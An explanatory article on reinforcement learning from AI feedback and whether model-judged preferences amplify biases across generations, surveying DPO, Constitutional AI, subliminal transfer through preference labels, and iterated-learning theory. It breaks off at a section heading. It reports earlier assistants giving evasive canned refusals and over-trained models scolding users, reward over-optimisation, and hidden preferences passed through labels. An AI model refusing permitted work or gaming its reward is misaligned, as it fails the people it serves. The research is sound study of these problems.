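# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback: does training on model-generated preferences amplify earlier biases?

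## How one model's judgements train the next

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a method for training language models in which another model, instead of a person, picks the better of two answers. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the success of ChatGPT. The judging model may have acquired a *bias* from its own training, meaning any systematic tendency that the developers did not mean to reward, such as favouring long answers, flattery, a particular word or a political position. A model trained on its judgements can acquire the same bias and go on to judge its own successors. Researchers disagree about whether such biases grow, stay the same or disappear as the cycle repeats.

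### From a pair of answers to a new model

A language model begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. The resulting model is good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. In an example from Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the pretrained version of Meta's large Llama 3.1 405B model continues an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush's name, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

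Developers turn such a model into an assistant through further training, which includes RLHF. Lambert outlines RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a model to respond to users' questions. They then collect preferences between answers and use them to fit a *reward model*, which scores any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the *policy*, so that its answers score higher.

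Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. This is a reason to collect comparisons instead of expert-written answers. In their running example, two models answer a question about who the president of South Africa is. One says "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds a reminder to check recent sources, and the user prefers that answer. A record of such a choice is called a *preference label*. In training, developers usually get both answers by sampling the policy itself twice on the same prompt. The label doesn't include the reason for the choice. This user may have wanted the right name or may have liked the careful tone, and a reward model fitted to thousands of such labels can end up rewarding either.

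Labels become scores through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ is the losing answer, and $\succ$ means "beats". The score of answer $y$ is $r(x, y)$, and the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change any probability. Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model. They replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, then train the whole model until the recorded winners tend to outscore the losers.

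The policy then learns by trial. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x, y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ is the pool of prompts and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen reference model, typically the policy as it stood before this step. The number $\tau$ sets the price of moving, and the whole second term is the *KL penalty*.

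The penalty exists because reward models make mistakes. A reward model learns from a limited sample of answers. Even if it is accurate on that sample, it can still misjudge the unusual answers that a policy starts to write as training pushes it towards higher scores. In *over-optimisation*, the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Liu and colleagues list repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers among the symptoms.

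Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. The penalised objective above has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

In words: take the reference model's probability for an answer and multiply it by a factor that grows with the answer's score. Read backwards, the same equation gives the score in terms of how far the policy has raised an answer's probability above the reference. Putting that into the Bradley–Terry formula yields a loss for each label:

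$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

with $\beta$ in the role of $\tau$. The loss falls when the policy raises the winner's probability, relative to the reference, by more than it raises the loser's. Whatever separates winners from losers in the labels, intended or not, goes straight into the policy.

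These formulas don't depend on who compares the responses. RLAIF replaces the human annotator with a model, the *judge*, and changes nothing else. A major reason is price. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one by a frontier model costs less than a cent. He also offers a rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic data "low-noise and high-bias". Careless mistakes by thousands of annotators tend to cancel out as the dataset grows, but if one judge applies the same bias to every pair, more data only trains the model to reproduce that bias more exactly. Human annotators can share a bias too, though, and the first full RLAIF system was partly a response to a case where they did.

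### Constitutional AI

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built that system in 2022. Its previous assistant, trained with RLHF, had become evasive. It gave canned refusals to sensitive questions, and after one objectionable question it could go on refusing for the rest of the conversation. It had learned this because crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant that would explain its objections, and to do so without any human labels on harmfulness. Humans guided the training on harmfulness only through short lists of written principles, the "constitution", and a handful of worked examples.

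The researchers started with a model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF only to be helpful. They gave it prompts designed to provoke bad answers, 42,496 written by people and 140,335 by a language model. For example, when asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then had it criticise its answer against a principle and rewrite it. The rewritten answer called the idea an invasion of privacy and advised against it. They did this four times for each prompt, with principles drawn at random from a set of 16. The researchers acknowledged that the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were still generally less harmful. They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

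In the next stage, AI feedback proper, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. The judge received a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, one principle, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and the unfinished line "The answer is:". The principles for this stage were a second list of 16. One was to choose the less harmful answer. Another was to choose the one that sounded more like something Martin Luther King Jr. or Gandhi might say, and a few included warnings against answers that were preachy or overreacted.

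Bai and colleagues recorded the judge's probability for each letter and scaled the two to add up to one. If (A) had a probability of 0.42 and (B) 0.18, the label became 0.7 for (A) and 0.3 for (B). These *soft labels* worked much better than rounding every verdict to 0 or 1. They suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 70 percent confidence were right about 70 percent of the time.

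This produced 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness, one for each prompt. The researchers combined them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both sets, so about 57 percent of its labels came from an AI judge. They then used that reward model for reinforcement learning.

The judge was normally a pretrained model, which had absorbed whatever biases its training text contained but had never been through preference training. In one variant, the researchers wanted the judge to reason step by step before choosing, so they used the helpful RLHF model, which typically wrote better reasoning. That variant made RLAIF a loop, because a model already shaped by one round of preference training supplied the labels for the next.

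The reasoning judge had usually picked a winner by the time it assigned probabilities to (A) and (B), so those probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and gave little indication of how close the two responses were in quality. Models trained on these labels learned to give more extreme answers. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a fixed range to the nearest edge of that range. A range of 20 to 80 percent helped slightly, 40 to 60 percent helped more, and they kept the narrower one. Clamping preserved which response the judge preferred but made most of the preferences much weaker. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, lowering a label from 0.99 to 0.60 reduces the corresponding gap between the two scores from 4.6 to 0.4.

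Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as more harmless than those trained on human labels, and the evasiveness had almost disappeared. However, training for too long made models scold users who asked harmful questions, or add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies to provocative prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one over-trained model rejected the idea, then assured the questioner of their worth and offered to listen.

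Nobody had written a principle asking for that. The researchers reworded the principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and this seemed to help, though they judged the improvement by impression rather than measuring it. This suggests that the judge's labels were at least partly responsible. A warm phrase probably helps in many individual comparisons, so a policy trained to score well will use it everywhere.

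### Answers, labels and weights

A habit like this can reach a later model through training text, preference labels or starting weights (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts), and Constitutional AI used all three. A fresh model was trained on the helpful RLHF model's rewritten answers. The judge's labels were used to train the reward model. Reinforcement learning then started from the weights of the model trained on the rewritten answers.

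Of these channels, answers pass on the most, because every sentence in a training example shows its author's vocabulary, tone and opinions. Laboratories use this channel deliberately. Anthropic's alignment science blog describes aligning Claude with model-written documents that reflect its constitution, with example answers to difficult questions, and with reinforcement learning in varied settings. Answers also reach later models unintentionally, because models' output ends up on the web, where pretraining text comes from. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes filtering mass-produced and templated pages out of the laboratory's web data to lower the risk of *model collapse*, the loss of diversity and quality in models that learn repeatedly from their predecessors' output.

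A judge that only picks a winner writes nothing that the policy sees, but its labels can still pass on preferences unrelated to the answers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found that labels alone could move a neutral model towards a judge's favourite animal, even when the answers being compared were strings of numbers.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the route more strictly. Their policies were two small models, each with one to two billion parameters, that wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model, given a preference for one animal by an instruction or by fine-tuning, and it scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. They trained the policies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that has the policy make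 several attempts at one prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. They paired every run with one in which the judge preferred a different animal, so that comparing the two would cancel out anything the judges had in common.

In 17 of 48 combinations of model, judge and task, the policy moved towards its own judge's animal. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the score on which the twin judges differed. They detected no transfer with judges from another model family. The shifts were small. Kim and Choi's yardstick is a change of about 7 percent in the relative likelihood of the two animal names, and in several settings the policy's sampled answers hardly changed. The finding shows that labels can transmit more than a judge's opinion about quality, but not that they transmit much this way. A preference for length or flattery can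 spread without a hidden channel, because it is visible in the winning answers.

Weights can also pass on a habit, without going through answers or labels. In *continual training*, each generation starts from the previous generation's weights, so it has the old habit before it trains on any new labels. A KL penalty measured from that starting point helps preserve the habit. If a developer goes back to the original pretrained model instead, this route is removed, and the habit survives only if answers or labels reintroduce it.

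### Inheritance, amplification and collapse

Suppose a policy writes long and short answers equally often and equally well, and a judge picks the long answer in 55 of every 100 pairs that contain one of each. A reward model fitted to those labels scores long answers higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. By the exact solution given earlier, training then multiplies the odds of a long answer by $e^{0.20/\tau}$. With $\tau = 1$, the policy ends up writing long answers 55 percent of the time, which matches the judge's preference. With $\tau = 0.1$, a far weaker penalty, it writes them 88 percent of the time. A small bias in the judge can therefore become a large one in the policy within a single *generation*, meaning one pass of answering, judging and training.

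The result over many generations depends on how the developer links them. The table gives the share of long answers in three versions of the loop, with $\tau = 1$ wherever there is a judge.

| Generation | Inheritance | Amplification | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 50% ± 5 |
| 3 | 55% | 65% | 50% ± 9 |
| 10 | 55% | 88% | 50% ± 15 |

*Inheritance* means that a bias passes from one generation to the next at about the same strength. This happens here if every generation starts again from the original model and is trained with the same judge.

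*Amplification* means that the bias grows from one generation to the next. In the table, each generation starts from its predecessor's weights, and the KL penalty is measured from that starting point, so the odds of a long answer rise by a factor of 1.22 each time, even though the judge's preference stays at 55 percent. If the developer also uses each new policy as the next judge, and if a policy that writes longer answers also rewards them more, the factor will rise too.

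In the collapse column, each generation learns to imitate 100 answers sampled from the one before, with no biased judge involved. If the sample happens to contain 53 long answers, the next generation starts at 53 percent, and nothing pushes the share back toward 50. Averaged over many runs, the share stays at 50 percent, and the ± figures show how far single runs typically fall from that average. Any single run drifts until it produces only long answers or only short ones. In a real model, the same drift affects every feature of the text at once, and rare features are the most likely to disappear.

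Inheritance and amplification both give 55 percent after one generation, so comparing one trained model with its starting point cannot tell them apart. An experiment needs at least a second generation, with the same prompts and sampling settings for every model. It also helps to use odds instead of percentages, because once 88 percent of a policy's answers are long, the percentage has little room to rise and growth will seem to slow.

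The judge's bias has to be measured separately. A researcher can show the judge pairs of answers with the same content, one of them padded, in both orders, and count how often it prefers the padded one. Researchers also need to check quality against an independent standard, because longer answers are sometimes better, and an increase in length that readers welcome is not a bias. Collapse shows up in the spread of a model's outputs rather than the average, so researchers can measure how much length varies, how many different answers the model gives to one prompt, and how much probability it still assigns to human writing it has not seen. They also need to repeat the training, because a single run that happens to drift towards long answers looks just like amplification.

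### How laboratories use AI feedback now

In November 2026, Lambert called RLAIF a default method in the research literature on post-training. He adds that companies still regard human preference data as a substantial advantage over their competitors, and he advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add human feedback as a project grows. The laboratories' own documents also describe a mix. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to selected partners in April, lists synthetic data from other models among the training material and states that Anthropic engages crowdworkers for "preference selection" to improve its models.

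Anthropic has widened its use of its constitution since 2022. An earlier Anthropic account described using it both when the model criticised and rewrote its own responses and when AI feedback chose the more harmless output. In January 2026, when it published a new constitution, Anthropic wrote that Claude itself uses the document to produce many kinds of training data, including suitable responses and "rankings of possible responses", all of which can help train future versions of Claude. In this arrangement, both the answers and the labels come from Claude models.

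Developers have also changed what they ask the judge. Many now use *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria written for a single prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some of its items leave little room for judgement, such as whether the answer gives exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. Others concern whether the language is engaging or the answer conveys intrigue, and these leave the judge about as much latitude as the 2022 principles did. A language model often writes the rubric too. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the technical reports for the Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all describe using criteria of this sort in training or data preparation, but often document them only partially. GLM-5's criteria for chat and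 role-play include expressiveness and creativity.

DeepSeek has gone furthest in training a model on its own judgements. Its V4 models learn from automatic checks on tasks with checkable results, such as code that must pass tests. For all other tasks, DeepSeek has dropped the separate reward model, which gave a single score. The policy itself grades the answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its writing. DeepSeek reports that this gives highly robust scores and needs only a minimal set of human annotations. Because the model writes and grades with the same weights, training changes its writing habits and grading preferences together.

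## The view that the loop compounds bias

In theory, bias can compound even if the judge never changes. A slight, constant preference is enough, as long as each model learns from the answers that won the previous round. Compounding is also easy to imagine in a loop like DeepSeek-V4's, in which the model grades its own answers.

### A judge that never changes

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this loop for image generators. A Midjourney user, for instance, gets four pictures for a prompt and asks for a larger version of one. The chosen pictures end up in public datasets, and later models train on them. The same mathematics applies when a language model chooses among candidate answers to a question.

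In each round the current model writes $K$ answers to a prompt, and the judge picks one. An answer's chance of winning is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is its score. With two answers this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The next model then learns to reproduce the winners. If it does so perfectly, the probability of each answer becomes

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\, e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} e^{r(y_i)}}\right]$$

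where $y_1, \dots, y_{K-1}$ are the rival answers, which come from the same model. The factor after the dot averages 1 over the model's answers and grows with the score, so high-scoring answers become more common at the expense of low-scoring ones. It can never exceed $K$. When the judge compares pairs, then, no answer can more than double its probability in one round. When $K$ is very large, the denominator settles near $K$ times the average of $e^{r}$, and the formula simplifies to

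$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\,\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Applying this $t$ times gives $p_t(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$. The exact solution of the RLHF objective is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$, so the two match when $\tau = 1/t$. With many candidates, $t$ rounds of picking and copying therefore have the same effect as one round of RLHF from the original model with a KL weight of $1/t$. This is why ten generations with $\tau = 1$ and one generation with $\tau = 0.1$ both ended at 88 percent in the earlier example of long answers.

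Ordinary RLHF compounds in the same way if, as in that example, each round measures its KL penalty from the latest model. In that case, $t$ rounds are equivalent to one round with a penalty weight of $\tau/t$. A developer can keep $\tau$ constant and see each policy stay close to the previous one, while the effective penalty for moving away from the original model shrinks towards zero.

Ferbach and colleagues also proved where the process ends. Their main inequality is

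$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest score within the original model's reach. As long as some answers score better than others, the variance is positive and the average has to rise. It cannot rise past the maximum, so the variance must eventually vanish, leaving a model whose answers all earn the top score. Variety that the judge is indifferent to can survive. If the original model gives top-scoring answers some probability, the final model produces only those, in their original proportions.

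A small example shows the speed. Take a habit that an answer either has or lacks, such as opening with a compliment to the user. Suppose that answers with a compliment win a share $w$ of their contests with plain ones, and that contests between two answers of the same kind are even. If a share $p$ of the model's answers contain a compliment, then $2p(1-p)$ of all pairs contain one answer of each kind, and only those pairs give the judge's preference anything to act on. The next model's share is

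$$p' = p + p(1-p)(2w-1)$$

The table starts from 10 percent, with $w = 0.55$.

| Round | Judge compares pairs | Judge picks from very many answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 15% | 23% |
| 10 | 23% | 45% |
| 20 | 44% | 86% |
| 30 | 68% | 98% |
| 40 | 86% | over 99% |

With pairs of candidates, the share passes one half in the 23rd round. With very many candidates, the odds grow by a factor of 1.22 per round, as in the example of long answers, and the share passes one half in the 11th round.

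The increase would be hard to detect in the early rounds. In the first, the share rises from 10 to 10.9 percent, but an evaluator who compared 1,000 answers from each model would face a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points in the difference. Whether 23 rounds is a lot depends on what a developer does in each round. If each one produces a released model, 23 rounds could take many years. A training run in which new answers are generated and judged at every update includes far more rounds, although a single update changes the model much less than a full round does in the formula.

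Ferbach and colleagues tried the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. In each of ten rounds, their model generated 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500 through repeated choices based on a score. When the score was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model ended up generating almost only aeroplanes.

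In another run, the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it named. The score did not explicitly favor any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the shares of the ten classes grew steadily more unequal. An AI judge could have the same effect if, for example, it gave confident prose high scores and the model wrote more confidently on one side of a political question.

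### A judge that changes with the model

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users' preferences change along with the model. They describe each output by a list of features and users' taste in the same terms. An output scores well if its features match that taste. After each round, the taste shifts a fixed fraction of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs, because people get used to what they see.

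When the judge is fixed, the judge's favourite output wins, but when users' taste follows the model, the loop has many possible end states. Wei and colleagues prove that if the model trains only on its own selected outputs, every distinguishable output has an end state in which the model produces only that output and users' taste matches it exactly. An output takes over completely if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's production and users' taste, a process they call "winner lock-in".

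The proof covers only models that start close to their final state. For categories with no features in common, it requires the category that eventually dominates to make up more than seven eighths of the model's output at the outset. Wei and colleagues tested an even start experimentally, again on CIFAR-10. Aeroplanes initially made up about 10 percent of the generated images. When the initial preference was for aeroplanes, their share passed 95 percent within 20 rounds, and when it was for cats, cats came to dominate in the same way.

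Since the model favoured neither class at the start, the judge's initial preference determined which class won. Each round replaced only 1 percent of that preference, so after 20 rounds the original still carried 82 percent of its weight. The main run therefore shows the effect of a nearly fixed judge more than that of a judge and a model influencing each other, though the researchers found the same lock-in when they varied the rate.

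All of this concerns human taste. The result carries over to an AI judge only if the judge changes as the policy does, either because each new policy becomes the next judge or because the developer trains the judge on the policy's output. If a laboratory reuses one frozen judge, the preference stays fixed, as in the earlier example. The result also requires that learning to write in a certain way makes a model prefer that way of writing when it grades. A model could instead learn to write longer answers without changing how it grades length. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted their users' opinions, but those findings are about people.

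The loop also compounds bias only if nothing else constrains the judge's preferences. If a rubric demands exactly five museum artefacts, the judge's standard on that point can't drift, however the model's style changes. In DeepSeek-V4 the judge and policy do change together, but the model is also trained directly on grading, which could pull its preferences away from its writing habits as easily as towards them.

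If the conditions do hold, a one-line change to the earlier example shows what follows. Let the judge's preference depend on how common the habit already is:

$$2w - 1 = c\,(2p - 1)$$

The number $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the judge follows the model. The judge is neutral when half of the answers have the habit, favours the habit when more than half do, and penalises it when fewer do. With $c = 1$, the judge prefers an answer with the habit exactly as often as the model writes one, and the new share is $3p^2 - 2p^3$. This is also the chance that a majority of three randomly chosen answers have the habit.

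| Round | Start at 45% | Start at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 55% |
| 2 | 39% | 61% |
| 4 | 26% | 74% |
| 6 | 8% | 92% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Two models that were hard to tell apart at the start have opposite habits after eight rounds. A smaller $c$ slows the divergence but doesn't change where the models end up. With $c = 0.2$, the distance from one half grows by about 10 percent a round at first.

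Some biases shrink under this kind of feedback. A habit found in 10 percent of answers dies out because the judge favors whatever most answers do, whereas the same habit became dominant under the fixed judge. A real judge would probably have some constant preference as well. If the judge picks the habit 55 percent of the time when half of the answers show it, and $c$ is 0.2, the tipping point falls from 50 percent to 25 percent. If the constant preference is stronger than the feedback, there is no tipping point, and the habit grows from any starting level above zero. To predict whether a habit will grow or shrink, a developer would therefore need to know both how common it is and how the judge treats it.

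### Chains of learners

Another argument for compounding doesn't depend on a judge. It comes from research on *iterated learning*, in which each person learns a language from the speech of someone who learned it the same way. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) showed that this process can turn weak biases in the learners into strong features shared by all languages. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models.

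Their learners follow Bayes' rule. A learner begins with a *prior*, $P_0(h)$, which gives a probability to each hypothesis $h$ about how the data arise. A hypothesis can be an explicit rule or something as loose as a style of writing. After seeing data $d$, the learner's belief in each hypothesis is

$$P(h \mid d) \;\propto\; P(d \mid h)\,P_0(h)$$

so a hypothesis with a high prior needs less evidence. For a language model, the prior stands for everything that makes one habit easier to pick up than another. In each generation a new learner with the same prior studies its predecessor's examples, adopts the most probable hypothesis and writes examples for the next learner. There may also be a filter that rules some hypotheses out, for instance by discarding answers that fail a test.

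Ren and colleagues prove that, after enough generations, the learners put all their belief in one hypothesis, at a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that the filter allows. This peak can be local, so the hypothesis with the highest prior overall doesn't always win. The original data affect the chain only once, but the prior affects every generation, so over a long chain even a slight bias in the prior determines the result. A filter prevents this only if it excludes the biased hypothesis, because when two hypotheses both pass, the learners settle on the one with the higher prior.

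The researchers tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral on a puzzle about which of several objects switch on a light. The model saw a few examples, guessed the rule and wrote new examples, which became the next generation's evidence. The models learned only from the prompt, and their weights did not change. To plant a bias, the researchers named one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. This made the models favor the rule that the screen's setting was "off". The bias usually grew over the generations, and it grew more readily when the examples gave weaker evidence about the true rule.

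They then added a filter, an outside program that checked each proposed rule against the eight original examples and reported any mistakes. The final rules got between 4.8 and 6.4 of the eight examples right on average without the filter, depending on the model, and between 6.5 and 7.7 with it. But the examples were compatible with the screen being off, so the filter did not count the planted bias as a mistake, and the bias survived at least as often as before in all four models. In one version of GPT-3.5, it survived in 100 percent of runs, up from 80 percent. A judge that selects for correctness can therefore improve a model without removing biases that are compatible with correct answers.

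In a looser task, the models invented acronyms over successive generations, each working from examples written in the previous one. They tended towards acronyms that are common English words. When 4 of the 20 starting examples were common words, the share of such acronyms rose to 94 percent, and when 2 were, it rose to 44 percent. A filter that passed on only the less common acronyms kept the final shares between 22 and 50 percent, from starting shares of 10 to 50 percent.

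In the experiment closest to RLAIF, Ren and colleagues had Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, write several answers to each prompt. Another language model ranked the answers for helpfulness, and the researchers used DPO to train Llama on the best and worst of them. They repeated this with new answers as the model changed. Its answers became much longer than the original model's, and also longer than those of a version trained with ordinary RLHF. Adding a sentence that told the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth while the answers stayed helpful, but pushing the preference for brevity too far sharply reduced helpfulness.

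Ren and colleagues count each update as a generation and take the result as support for their theory, but it fits the fixed-judge argument at least as well. The policy learned from one outside judge throughout, and changing that judge's instructions changed the length of the answers, which suggests that the judge's preferences drove the growth more than the policy's own prior did. The helpfulness scores also came from a language model, so some of the apparent gain may reflect GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

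Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested the theory by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B over ten generations, without preference labels. In each generation, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them, so any habit that grew could only have been passed on through the text. They repeated every condition with five random seeds.

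One bias grew as the theory predicts. Regular verb forms are easier for models, and the share of regular forms in a fixed set of English verbs rose from 62 to 87 percent. It also rose in German and Turkish. By the third generation, rare verbs were becoming regular, with "wrung" changing to "wringed", though "went" mostly remained until the end. Part of the increase may come from the sampling method used to generate the models' text, which makes likely words even more likely and drops the least likely ones, favouring common patterns before any learning takes place.

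The researchers also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, on a scale where human text scores 0.43. This measure rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Guo and colleagues point out that Ren and colleagues' theory of steady amplification does not predict such a reversal. Discarding 30 percent of the passages at random made no real difference, but keeping the best 70 percent, as scored by a larger model on tests of comprehension, consistency and summarising, held the measure at 0.48.

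The quality filter also slowed the growth of regular verbs, which reached 71 percent instead of 87, although none of its tests concerned verb forms. Perhaps passages with many wrong verb forms tended to fail the tests for other reasons. In the light puzzle, by contrast, a filter for correctness did not change the planted bias. A selection step can therefore strengthen or weaken a bias, depending on what tends to accompany that bias in the text.

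### Picking the likeliest hypothesis or sampling

The argument from iterated learning depends on learners always adopting the most probable hypothesis, as Ren and colleagues' learners do. Learners could instead sample, adopting a hypothesis with a probability of 60 percent in 60 percent of cases. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) had already shown in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* that the chain then settles at the prior, wherever it started.

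Their example has two languages, A and B, which agree on half of all objects. Each learner hears one utterance, which is wrong 5 percent of the time, and has a prior of 60 percent for A. If learners sample, 60 percent speak A in the long run. If they pick the most likely language, the paper's formula gives about 95 percent. Half of the time, the utterance concerns an object on which the languages agree, so it gives the learner no evidence. A learner that samples then chooses A 60 percent of the time, while one that picks the most likely language always chooses A. A prior of 51 percent would lead to the same result, because under this rule any preference for A, however slight, decides every uninformative case.

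If language models sample, a chain of imitators inherits the prior without exaggerating it, and a bias stronger than the prior fades. But language models don't fit this description exactly. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) acknowledge in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) tested several models from 2024. They told a model the results of ten coin flips, asked how many heads to expect in 100, used the answer to simulate ten more flips, and repeated the process. A chain of samplers should end up in the same place whatever the first ten flips were.

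Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B behaved like samplers. GPT-4o mini did not. Its final answers depended on the first ten flips, and it scaled up the proportion it had seen, with no sign of a prior. Its chains drifted to all heads or all tails by chance, so it lacked the kind of bias that a prior could amplify. When Cui and Yu asked about life expectancy, every model they tested behaved like a sampler. The behaviour seems to vary with the task as well as the model.

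These were answers to prompts, and training may work differently. Griffiths and Kalish mention that the usual method of training neural networks can be interpreted as picking the most likely hypothesis. They also show that a learner that averages over all hypotheses when producing data counts as a sampler, and a language model that reproduces the mix of styles in its training text comes close to doing this. The distinction matters less with a large training set, because the evidence outweighs the prior whether the learner picks the most likely hypothesis or samples. Ren and colleagues accept that very large samples slow their chain, since each learner ends up close to its predecessor. Laboratories train on far more than the handful of examples in the light puzzle, so any growth in bias from the prior alone could be slow.

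The argument from a fixed judge still holds despite this objection. It assumes that each model has no prior and copies the winners faithfully. The bias grows because the judge favours it in every round. Training on winners, or generating text with settings that favour likely words, also shifts the model in a way that pure sampling does not.

### How far the growth can go

The fixed-judge argument is also idealised, because Ferbach and colleagues assume that a model can represent any set of probabilities and learns from unlimited data. Under those assumptions, selection can only multiply the probabilities that the first model assigns to its answers, so an answer that starts at zero stays there. The final answers are the best that the first model could already produce.

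A real model generalises from the winning answers. If they are slightly longer than average, it may learn to write answers longer than any it has seen, or become more formal because long answers in its training text were formal. Limited capacity can therefore spread a bias further than the formula allows, but it can also stop a bias early if the model cannot change one habit without weakening others that the judge rewards.

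Limited data matter most for rare habits. Suppose that a habit appears in one answer in a thousand and the judge barely favours it. If a developer keeps 2,500 answers per round, as in the CIFAR-10 runs, there is about an 8 percent chance that none of them shows the habit. The next model then has no examples of the habit to learn from, so selection cannot make it more common.

The argument also assumes that the judge keeps preferring a trait as it gets stronger. In the example of compliments, $p$ is the share of answers that contain one, so growth to 100 percent means that every answer opens with a compliment, not that the compliments become more lavish. For that, the judge would have to prefer the more lavish of two compliments however lavish both already were. Many judges probably stop preferring more of a trait at some point. For example, a judge that prefers 300 words to 200 may still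 prefer 2,000 words to 3,000.

Ferbach and colleagues tested a case of this kind by training a model on points scattered around eight centres. They scored each generated point by its closeness to one chosen centre, and every point within a set radius of that centre got the same top score. The theory predicts that the model will stop generating points around the other seven centres. Its output should then spread over the whole circle rather than shrink to a single spot, because no point inside the circle has an advantage. The model's output did collapse onto the chosen centre.

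Length bias would have such a limit if the judge preferred longer answers only up to 500 words. Training would then push short answers towards 500 words but no further. A developer can look for a limit by showing the judge pairs of answers that are both much longer than the current model usually writes. If the judge still picks the longer one, further training would make the model's answers longer still.

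## The view that copying preserves or weakens a bias

It is less clear why a bias would grow when no judge favours some answers over others. If a model opens 10 percent of its answers with a compliment, a successor that is trained on those answers and imitates them well should do so at the same rate. On this view, models inherit a bias at about its original strength, and copying errors may gradually weaken it.

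### A limit on growth

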